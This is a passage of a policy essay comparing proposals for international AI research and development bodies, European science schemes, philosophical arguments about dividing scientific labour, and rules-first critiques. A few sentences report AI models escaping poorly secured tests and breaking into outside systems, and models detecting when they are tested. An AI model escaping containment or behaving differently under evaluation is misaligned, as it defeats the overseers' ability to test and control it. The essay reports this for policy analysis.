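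*International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that a blanket ban would also stop companies from developing useful systems. This work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes giving an international project a monopoly only over large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. AI that improves AI could speed up progress so much that people would have little time to respond. Companies could still train other large models under close inspection, and governments would subsidise helpful tools, such as AI for forecasting or for finding treaties that benefit both sides.

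This version is the most attractive to industry, but its limits may be impossible to enforce. Forethought acknowledges that someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. Coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A model that is very good at writing ordinary software will probably be good at AI research too, so a rule against models that can do AI research could also cover ordinary coding models.

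| Proposal | What the project takes on | Who has to join | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (Collaborative) | Buying or developing AI and spreading access | Donors, AI companies and the countries that would use it | Any dangerous models it holds |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Building trustworthy models alongside companies | European countries and a few allies | Research open to misuse, and the most capable models |
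| Forethought | Only the most dangerous large training runs | The United States and key allies, with companies accepting inspection | The project's models and how to build them |
| Brundage | All work on the most capable systems | The United States and its companies, chip-making countries and, before long, China | Model weights and some training methods |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | All advanced AI, with a ban elsewhere | Nearly every country that could train a large model | Nearly everything, including some safety research |

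A project that works alongside companies can begin with whichever countries are willing to pay, but one that replaces them needs the United States and the countries that control the supply of chips. Among the chip-supplying countries, Brundage names Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the project will also have to deal with China before long, because of China's strength in AI and Taiwan's role in chip production. The European blueprint is therefore much easier to start than the others, but it would let the American and Chinese companies continue as before.

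Secrecy also affects how much a project can improve safety elsewhere. A programme that only studies safety can publish most of its results, but Hausenloy and colleagues warn that one that builds advanced AI might not be able to. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, which would be easier to control, other developers could apply the method to their largest models and make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from its own member countries, and much of its safety knowledge would no longer be a public good in practice. Brundage would protect the weights and perhaps divide up knowledge of training methods, but keep the rest open, because too much secrecy could make outsiders compete harder.

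These five proposals for joint development are not fully independent of one another. Brundage was one of Ho's co-authors and commented on the European blueprint, and Hausenloy commented on Brundage's plan. Nobody has yet tried any of the proposals at the scale proposed.

### Would it add another competitor?

Some critics see a joint project as a distraction. Others fear it would worsen the race to build advanced AI. Another well-funded developer might make it harder for the existing ones to slow down. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a country could lose the race, the rivalry could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI.

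This objection applies most strongly to the European blueprint. Petropoulos and colleagues want their institution to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one" and to eventually be able to advance the most capable systems in the world. They answer that it would set an example on safety that others would have to match, and that it would concentrate on methods companies neglect. This reply is reasonable as long as those methods differ from what companies do. If one of them worked well, companies would presumably adopt it, and the institution would then be competing with them.

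Brundage has a stronger answer, because a merger reduces the number of competitors. Today several companies are close together, and any that pauses may fall behind. A combined project with a large lead could spend more time on safety, and outsiders would gain less by neglecting it. But until the project had that lead, it would be one more competitor. Brundage also accepts that outside rivals would limit how long it could pause. If some level of ability is dangerous no matter who reaches it, even a rival far behind the project could cause a disaster.

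An international project's membership matters as much as its size. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States found the project with eight allies and encourage China to join later, because it assumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder. It lists racing or conflict with China as a drawback of this plan compared with a project led by the United Nations. Countries outside the project would receive cheap access to AI, shares in the project and promises to respect their sovereignty if they stopped training frontier models. China might prefer its own models to such promises. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so an alliance that looked like an attempt to win such a race could start the one it was meant to prevent.

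A joint project could also be unable to pause when its safety tests fail. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely, rather than to shut it all down?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that managers would go ahead after a safety test had failed three times, because another delay would be embarrassing. It cites the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Two accidents are weak evidence that managers would give in after three failures, but an institution that had spent billions on data centres would be under real pressure to continue. Brundage suggests giving the staff and computers other work during a pause, such as developing beneficial applications, which would at least make waiting less expensive.

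### Who would control it?

Whoever controlled an AI project far ahead of all others might also gain great power outside AI. Forethought thinks that after a fast enough burst of progress, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. To guard against this, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies governed by temporary rules, since no member would want another to take over.

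The draft proposes a body based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and every founder's leaders would have a switch to shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

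Some of this depends on technology that may not be ready. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". A model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, and Brundage wrote in late 2024 that the protected parts of AI chips could not hold a full-sized model. Without better hardware, a government that seized a data centre while the model was running might get the weights anyway. This is a good reason to do the security research before the joint training, as Brundage proposes, and to pursue the hardware programmes in the European blueprint.

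Brundage also concedes that a badly designed project could concentrate power more than competition between companies does. The reply is that many people can share control of a system in one place, as CERN's members share control of its accelerators. The public could help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, riskier decisions could need wider approval, and randomly chosen citizens could make some of them. The comparison with CERN is only partly reassuring, though, because a government that seized an accelerator would gain little power over its neighbours. Forethought only tentatively favours an international project, and counts the concentration of power among its main doubts when it compares one with well-regulated private companies.

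*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a version of that private alternative in which companies would continue to develop AGI under government rules, but investors from any country could buy shares in them. This is close to how things already work, and it would spread the profits without a treaty or a new laboratory. It would do less for a joint research agenda, because a small stake rarely gives a country much say over which safety problems a company studies.

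## The case for a broad agenda of science and public benefit

Most countries will never host or own much of a frontier AI laboratory, but their scientists could still use AI. A hospital might want a diagnostic tool trained on local patients, and a linguist might want a model for a language with too few speakers to interest a company. Supporters of a broad agenda would fund work like this in every field, along with research on how AI affects jobs, law and public trust. They argue that companies already spend heavily on general-purpose models and neglect problems that bring in no revenue.

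Supporters of a broad agenda can point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two million researchers use it. According to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), AlphaFold depended on high-quality experimental data from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a public body. But a company built the system, so AlphaFold is better evidence for public spending on data than on models.

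### An institute for every discipline

*Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for a broad agenda. In July 2023, the European Commission asked its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a panel of seven scientists, how to speed up the responsible use of AI in science. The group delivered the report the following April.

They proposed a publicly funded European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS, with sites across the continent. It would give researchers at public universities and institutes computing power, cleaned datasets, training and access to AI specialists. A separate funding council would award grants in all the sciences, including the humanities. A historian who wanted to analyse thousands of handwritten parish registers, for example, could get a grant from the council and computing time and technical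 help from the institute.

The advisers wanted to help researchers in any field, especially those that rarely use AI, and wrote that the focus "should not be a single flagship objective". Part of the problem was that many scholars, even some leading AI experts, barely knew how to access the tools and computers Europe already had. The advisers also worried about commercial models, whose secrecy makes results hard to reproduce and leaves scientists dependent on the companies.

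The advisers' preferred subjects included personalised health, advanced materials, social cohesion, the EU's climate programme and a digital model of the Earth. They also wanted funding for research that companies neglect because it isn't lucrative, such as work on disabling diseases. They suggested collecting data on Europe's many languages and on substitutes for rare earth metals. They also recommended grants for philosophical, legal and ethical research on AI in science, and studies of AI's limits as a research method.

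### Too narrow, too dispersed and without a price

Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, helped to found CLAIRE, the network that had campaigned for six years for a CERN for AI. According to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024), he was pleased that the idea was gaining ground but disappointed that the advisers' plan covered all the sciences but no other uses of AI. He thought that AI for engineering, manufacturing and public administration was also very important. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who had requested the advice, replied that science was probably one of the best uses of AI. A Commission official added that Europe could lead the world in scientific tools instead of copying American chatbots.

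Hoos also wanted one central facility with supercomputers used only for AI. He feared that governments could set up a dispersed institute cheaply by renaming existing schemes that did not work well. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, answered that a single site was outdated now that people work from home, and that a dispersed institute would include all parts of Europe. Kimmo Koski, the head of a Finnish computing centre, pointed out that most CERN scientists are based elsewhere anyway. A Commission source also doubted that member states would ever agree on one location. Several sites seem sensible for an institute that mainly hands out tools, data and training, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the institute is new or just existing schemes under a new name.

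The advisers gave no cost for EDIRAS, and Grobert said this was for the Commission to decide. CLAIRE and euRobotics, a robotics association, had asked for €100 billion over six years. The lack of a cost for EDIRAS matters more for a broad plan than for a narrow one, because the number of disciplines an institute can serve depends on its budget.

Hoos complained that the advisers had not consulted him or much of the AI community, although an adviser to the science academies behind the evidence review said they had spoken to a member of CLAIRE's wider core team. CLAIRE had been struggling to be heard for some time. In *We need a CERN for AI*, Rueland (2024) studied why its idea had reached EU policymakers informally but never their official agenda. She blames turf battles between scientific lobbies, fragmented EU funding for AI, the campaigners' lack of experience, money and time, and the way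 they framed the idea.

### What RAISE has received

The Commission source told Science|Business that the most likely next step was a pilot inside Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and that the pilot could grow from 2028. The Commission did roughly that in November 2025, when it launched the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a "virtual institute" that pools computing power, data, talent and research money.

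RAISE aims to help scientists in all disciplines use AI and to improve AI itself, including its safety and reliability. Most of the work would happen in networks of leading researchers, with each network devoted to one discipline or to advancing AI. A materials network, for instance, would share data, train models on it and use the models to find materials to test in automated laboratories.

RAISE's funding figures range from small grants to long-term targets. The figures below come from the Commission's strategy and its press release *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. Those for the first calls come from *HORIZON EUROPE*, a summary by the consultancy Welcomeurope.

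| Purpose | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot, 2026–27 | €108 million | Allocated within Horizon Europe |
| Research and doctoral networks | €75 million | Allocated under the pilot |
| First two calls for research networks | €27.8 million | Applications closed in April 2026 |
| Coordinating the scientific community | €3 million | Funded from the 2025 budget |
| Access to planned "AI gigafactories" (very large public-private computing centres) | Up to €600 million | A ceiling |
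| All AI research in Horizon Europe | Over €3 billion a year | An aim |

The pilot's €108 million comes to about €54 million a year, or about 8% of the roughly €700 million Horizon Europe was already putting into AI for science in 2025. The whole pilot is roughly a thousandth of what CLAIRE and euRobotics had asked for. The funding for computing would make a much bigger difference, but it depends on the gigafactories.

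Progress in 2026 was modest. One of the first two calls was mainly for materials scientists. The other covered agriculture and environmental pollution, according to *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025), a notice from HaDEA, the EU agency that handles the applications. A briefing for applicants to the materials call, *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, gives "Not at present" as the answer to a question about plans for follow-up funding. In June, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and the Commission was seeking scientists for RAISE's academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

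In October the Commission opened three online platforms for RAISE. One of them, the RAISE Hub, is meant to be a single place to find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). This at least addresses the advisers' finding that scholars didn't know what was available.

The Commission also began collecting pledges from companies and foundations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first signatories. Signatories can contribute models, computing time, data, software licences or training, and the Commission will review their progress every year. Mistral and CERN also agreed to build what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics, a general model that physicists could adapt to different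 tasks.

These gifts stretch a small budget, but they fit poorly with the reasons for having a public institute. The advisers wanted to free scientists from closed commercial models, and the Commission warns in its own strategy that researchers who turn to private providers can get locked in. A biologist who builds three years of work on a donated model would be in trouble if the donor withdrew it. A fund with more money of its own could insist on open models, or at least on a guaranteed period of access.

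### Is it a CERN?

Hoos later took his complaint further. Writing with Morten Irgens, his deputy at CAIRNE (CLAIRE's present name), he accused the Commission of "playing with words" when it compared its AI initiatives to CERN. Hoos and Irgens describe its AI-for-science plan as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe grant calls. They list six features that they think made CERN succeed:

- a treaty between governments
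- independence from industry and from any single government or institution, with public money only
- a scientific and a political delegate from each member country
- large, stable funding over decades
- a single main site
- scientists who come for a while and then take what they have learned back home

RAISE falls well short of that standard. It has no treaty, no central site and no assured funding beyond the pilot, and it accepts help from companies. It does plan fellowships and staff exchanges, so it has something like the sixth feature.

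Whether RAISE needs a central hub depends on what it is for. The Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE to build trustworthy general-purpose models, and argues in its *Response to the call for evidence* that this would require a hub. An archaeologist who needs a better way to sort pottery does not need one. Short-term funding would harm both kinds of work. A dataset that many fields rely on needs staff to maintain it for decades, and researchers will hesitate to build on one that may lose its staff after two years. A broad programme needs long-term money more than any of the other five features.

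In June 2025, the Commission received a compromise proposal from four existing laboratories: CERN, EMBL, the astronomy organisation ESO and the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble. Their paper, *A European Strategy for AI in science*, proposes an AI Research Council to set the overall direction and oversee the work. A small number of centres of excellence, some of them inside the big laboratories, would carry it out. All disciplines would share a common foundation, including legal and ethical advice. Researchers would check whether AI was the best approach to a scientific question before developing a tool for it.

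That check would help a broad programme turn away projects that use AI mainly to attract money. The laboratories also have long experience of running shared facilities. But they were proposing a role for themselves, and they gave no budget either. A council dominated by physics, biology and astronomy might also give little attention to the social sciences. The Commission has so far chosen a looser arrangement, with an advisory board and networks that apply for grants.

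### Countries without an AI industry

RAISE is a European scheme, but the case for breadth is in some ways stronger outside Europe. In the United Nations' *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), a report on ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that countries without them could end up merely consuming other countries' AI or supplying the resources to make it. The American and Chinese governments, which both have large AI industries, have made offers to such countries.

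The American one was the Global AI Research Agenda. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the State Department and USAID, the foreign aid agency, to write it with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, so one government's departments compiled an agenda for research around the world. The order asked them for principles and priorities for developing and adopting AI safely and beneficially outside the United States. It also asked them to consider how AI would affect jobs in different countries and to recommend ways to reduce the harm. A model that passes every technical test can still put a country's call centres out of business, and a narrow safety agenda would leave out that kind of effect.

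The departments published the agenda in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration closed USAID later that year. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the agenda never had a budget for Congress to cancel. No other government had signed the agenda or was obliged to carry on the work.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Early press coverage, such as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, mentioned research partnerships, along with training and the sharing of open-source models. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the aims as international cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair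 direction" (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists the main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

Neither account includes a research budget, a list of topics or a way of awarding grants, so WAICO does not appear to have a research programme. It may add one, because it is still being set up. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China became the first founding member, of 38 by then, to approve the agreement. It describes the focus as practical partnerships and building skills in poorer countries. Support for open-source software could help scientists in those countries, who can adapt a free model to local needs, but they would have to find their own research funding.

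### Can an agenda this broad set priorities?

Critics usually complain that a broad agenda covers everything and so sets no priorities. This is largely true of the advisers' text. Their preferred subjects run from batteries to social cohesion, in no particular order, and they also wanted to support every other discipline. A minister with €50 million to spend could have quoted them to justify almost any choice.

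When the Commission wrote the first calls for research networks, however, it chose specific subjects: materials, agriculture and pollution. A broad agenda therefore leaves the choice to whoever drafts the calls, which is a weakness if the public debate has stopped by then. The weakness would be greater in an international fund, where each government would push its own subject during drafting.

Another way to choose topics is to let scientists propose them, then fund the best applications. The European Research Council already works like this, and its grants for AI in science came to around €450 million in 2023, over four times the budget of the whole RAISE pilot. So a programme can be open to every field and still be highly selective.

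Open competition puts the people whom the broad agenda is supposed to help at a disadvantage, because experienced groups write the strongest applications. In a worldwide fund, a university in Malawi would have to compete with one in Munich. The advisers had wanted to reach researchers who were new to AI, but RAISE already favours experienced ones, since its networks bring together leading researchers and materials science was already using AI. Selected EU research projects can also get priority on Europe's shared supercomputers without a second review, which leaves less computing time for everyone else.

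A fund could deal with this by reserving shares of its budget for newcomers, poorer countries and social research, and holding a separate competition for each. Its members would have to agree on the shares before applications came in, since reviewers can't make that political choice for them.

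## The case against a single agenda

Plans for safety research, joint development and science with public benefits all assume that countries should agree on what to study. Some critics object that science advances fastest when many groups choose their own problems. Others think the world needs enforceable rules for AI more than it needs further research, and that a joint programme would distract governments from writing those rules.

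### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to a group of helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group will achieve little more than that person could alone. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to the piece somebody else has just placed. Scientists do the same when they read one another's results and pick the next problem that suits their abilities. Polanyi argued that nobody can plan the steps because nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, and that an authority that tried would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

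One of Polanyi's examples was a BBC programme in January 1945, on which he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked to name technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein published it. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story supports Polanyi on discovery, because no funder could have picked relativity for its uses, but it supports him less on application, since a government-directed project built the bomb.

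A closer parallel to today's lists of AI priorities dates from the summer of 1945, when the committee that advised on grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to identify neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to write the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research to the universities, which seem to have ignored the advice. One was for analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, who was the professor of physical chemistry there. He concluded that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices. The episode is weaker evidence than he thought, because the Society could only make recommendations. A list without a budget may have no effect even if its priorities are right, which is also a risk for the Singapore Consensus.

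Frontier AI fits Polanyi's picture badly. His helpers can all see the puzzle, and he explicitly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. But most AI research and development now happens in industry, out of public view, as Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, point out in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). A public programme that published its results would let researchers see more of the puzzle.

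Polanyi also judged success by the progress of science itself. He called the aim of steering research toward public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical", though he allowed that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. Someone who thinks advanced AI is an emergency could accept most of his argument and still want an agenda.

He also thought it made no difference whether the money came from one large central fund or many sources, as long as funders backed the people and subjects that scientists considered most promising. He would probably have been satisfied with an international version of the European Research Council, which lets scientists propose the topics. His argument is therefore much stronger against fixing topics in advance than against a common budget.

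If scientists agree on which approach is most promising, a fund that follows their opinion may put all its money into that approach. Polanyi accepted that keeping out cranks would sometimes harm good unorthodox work. Later philosophers tried to work out how great that harm could be.

### Ten teams and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone uses it. But only model-building would have worked in this case. The chemists never find the structure because their individually sensible choices put all of the group's effort into one method.

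An invented example shows how much a community can lose in this way. Suppose ten teams are looking for a way to make AI agents reliably obey an order to stop, and they have two independent methods. With *n* teams working on it, the better method has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of success and the other has a 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance. The first team on the better method gives it a 30% chance and the second raises that to 45%, but the tenth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The chance never passes 60%, however many teams join.

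With six teams on the better method and four on the other, the methods have about a 59% and a 28% chance of working, respectively. The chance that both fail is 0.41 × 0.72, or about 29%, so the chance that at least one works is about 71%.

| Teams on the better method | Teams on the other method | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 65.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% |
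| 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 69.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 30.0% |

Moving one team gains six percentage points, more than half of the possible improvement. The exact split matters much less. A committee that mistakenly ranked the weaker method first and gave it six teams would still have a 69% chance of success, compared with 30% if it backed only that method.

These figures assume that the methods are independent. If both relied on the same mistaken idea about how AI systems learn, they would tend to fail together, and splitting the teams would gain little. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed instead that at most one method could work, so the two chances add up and the six-four split succeeds 87% of the time. For the same kind of curve, he gives the best number of teams on the better method as *n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*, where *N* is the number of teams, *p*₁ and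 *p*₂ are the methods' ceilings, and *k* measures how quickly their chances of success rise as teams are added. With the numbers above, *k* is ln 2 and the formula gives 5.5, so five teams would do as well as six. A funder should therefore look for approaches that would fail for different reasons, not just for many projects.

Kitcher also assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer. That assumption is a bigger problem for AI safety than for chemistry, because a method might pass every available test and still fail later.

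### Who arranges the split

The example supports variety, but it doesn't show that science should go without a coordinator. A planner could pay for six teams on one method and four on the other. Kitcher himself starts with a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to problems. The European blueprint for a joint laboratory is somewhat similar, since the laboratory would run several programmes on different neglected approaches.

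Kitcher then shows that a community may not need a planner. Suppose each of the ten teams cares only about winning a prize, and whenever a method works, one of the teams that used it wins a prize, each with an equal chance. If all ten use the better method, each has a 6% chance of the prize. A team that moves to the other method on its own has a 15% chance, so somebody will move. Others follow until seven teams use the better method and three use the other, at which point no team gains by moving. The overall chance of success is then 70.2%, almost as high as the best a planner could achieve.

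Ambition does not always work so well. Kitcher also considered methods that make slow progress until enough people work on them. Suppose that each of the two methods needs five teams to reach its ceiling, and that a lone team has only about a tenth of that chance. Five teams on each would succeed 72% of the time. But if all ten were on the better method, a team that switched by itself would cut its chance of the prize from 6% to 3%, so none would switch. Even if a funder started with five teams on each, a team on the weaker method would want to switch, because that would raise its chance from 6% to 10%. The split would last only if somebody kept paying for the second method. New approaches to AI may often have this problem if they need expensive computing before they show results.

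A coordinator can also do harm by backing a single approach, as neuroscientists complained that Europe's Human Brain Project did. Unlike Kitcher's monarch, a real committee cannot judge the merits of theories without error, and it can only divide its money among methods it has heard of and takes seriously. Independent funders make different mistakes, so one may back an idea that the others have turned down. This is a good reason to keep national funders alongside an international programme, and to leave some of the programme's money open to proposals outside its list.

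### When everyone drops the same idea

Variety also has to last long enough, because a community can abandon the right idea without anyone behaving badly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in 2010 with the history of stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, doctors suspected both bacteria and excess acid as causes. In 1954 a prominent specialist reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up on bacteria. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. About thirty years went into reducing acid, the less useful treatment, before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established that bacteria were the main cause. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

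Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. They start with random beliefs and always use whichever method currently looks better. After each round they update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group was less likely to settle on the better method than when each scientist heard from only two others. A run of bad luck could turn a well-connected group against the better method, and then nobody tested it again. In Polanyi's open puzzle, helpers who see the same misleading piece may likewise all make the same mistake.

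Stubbornness could protect a group from this. When the simulated scientists began with very firm beliefs, the fully connected groups did best, because an early setback no longer persuaded everyone to switch. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, they often failed to agree. Zollman therefore argued for "transient" diversity, which lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this idea to teams in general, and argues that many things known to improve a group's solutions work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer.

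The simulated methods were almost equally good, which made the better one unusually hard to identify. When the difference is obvious, nearly every group finds the better method, and limiting communication only slows the work down. Simulations and one well-chosen medical case are also weak evidence about AI research. A funder could pay a few teams to continue with an unpopular method and publish what they find, so it wouldn't need to keep results secret. Scientists have little reason to do this unprompted, since the team that tests the less promising method gives up work on a better prospect while everyone else learns from the result. The models therefore support having a coordinator for this purpose, as long as it also decides in advance when to stop paying.

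### Rules before research

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. Its author, who helped draft a public appeal for "red lines", or limits that AI developers must not cross, argues that the kind of joint laboratory governments might actually agree to, one that tries to catch up with the leading companies, would do little for safety. The author thinks a pause combined with a merger of those companies would do much more, and would support it, but doesn't expect their chief executives to accept it. In the discussion below the essay, the author adds that a safety centre without enforcement powers would not change companies' incentives.

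Governments should therefore agree on red lines first, then set up a body to check compliance. This body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections.

The argument needs two premises. The first, which the essay states outright, is that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, not research and development. If companies were willing to follow any safety rule but nobody knew which ones worked, research would be the bottleneck. But according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, companies failed to use some known safeguards, which suggests that enforcement is at least part of the problem. The second premise is that time is short. The author writes that anyone who expects catastrophic risks within months or years should try to "stop the hemorrhage" first. If the danger were decades away,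 governments could do the research before they wrote the rules.

The essay also argues that governments can act before the technical details are settled. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every threshold, and experts are working with the EU's AI Office to fill in the gaps. Countries agreed on the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer before they adopted specific controls in the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone case could also support doing research first, because the Vienna Convention mostly committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring.

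### The calls of September and October 2026

Several prominent groups asked for international rules in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who had led the safety discussions at the UN meeting on AI governance in July, proposed that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also wanted companies to publish their safety procedures, and someone to monitor incidents after release.

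Two days later, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that more than 20 leaders, including some from Finland and Norway, had called for mandatory safety testing and shared incident reporting. They also raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models.

Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) puts the number at 420. They were responding to incidents in which AI models had escaped from poorly secured tests and broken into outside systems. The signatories wanted an international body to set standards for containing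 models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first and to submit to independent oversight.

The press accounts of the leaders' statement and the scientists' letter mention no joint research programme. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay come closer to proposing one, but they mainly want governments to use existing science. They ask for a formal channel to bring the UN scientific panel's evidence into the negotiations before the next meeting in May 2027, and for a trust fund to help poorer countries, researchers and civil society take part.

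The signatories may still value research. Bengio signed the letter and also helped to steer the Singapore Consensus, so he evidently wants both rules and research. The calls show strong demand for rules, but they give no guidance on how a finance ministry should divide its money between an inspectorate and a laboratory.

The reaction to them suggests that political will is scarce. Reuters notes that six leading American technology companies had signed a White House accord a month before the letter, but it was voluntary and had no formal means of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has attributed the incidents mainly to engineering failures. His view casts doubt on the need for a new global body, but not on containment standards,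 which are meant to prevent such failures.

### What the rules would depend on

Supporters of a research programme can reply that many of these rules need methods that do not yet exist. If a treaty banned the release of any model that could attack a power grid without human help, inspectors would need a test that gave the same result in different countries and revealed the model's real abilities. Neither is assured, because some models already detect when they are being tested, and the first guidance from the international network of evaluators covers only automated tests.

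Choosing the threshold is difficult too. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* says that President Trump signed an executive order in June under which the National Security Agency will define a threshold for cyber capabilities, keep it classified and share it with developers. The paper cites the order as a sign of momentum for red lines. But a classified threshold could hardly serve as an international one, because other countries could not check how it was applied.

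A treaty also needs a way to catch violations, as an article in Lawfare notes. Nuclear inspectors can track physical material, but the weights of an AI model are a file that someone can copy. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage adds that the 2015 nuclear agreement was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate if it broke the rules. With AI, he thinks it plausible, though not certain, that a decisive change could take hours, minutes or even seconds. Inspections twice a year would then be of little use, and governments would need new ways to monitor chips or data centres. Rival states might be able to study those methods together.

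The case for doing research first is stronger for some rules than for others. Governments could require developers to isolate dangerous models during early testing, or to report serious incidents, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Cheating would still be hard to detect, but national inspectors could catch some violations. The case is much stronger for limits on what models can do, and for any treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

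Research sometimes also depends on rules. According to Reuters, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, and lifted the block only two days before the scientists' letter. A larger research budget would not have secured that access for the British scientists, but a binding agreement might have protected it. A government that accepted the rules-first argument could still pay for research, but it would start with the tests and inspection methods that a treaty needs, and would probably not pay for a laboratory to train its own frontier models.

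## Whether AI specialists agree on what comes first

Governments could defend a common research agenda more easily if specialists agreed on which topics should come first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out points of broad agreement but does not rank them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) attempted a ranking in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their respondents broadly agreed that testing and monitoring AI systems deserves more money. The order of the topics is much less certain because it depends on a few answers and on how IAPS asked the questions.

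### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical research in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on those areas, to rate them. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area in those categories, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

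The statement on importance said that solving an area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability said that an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

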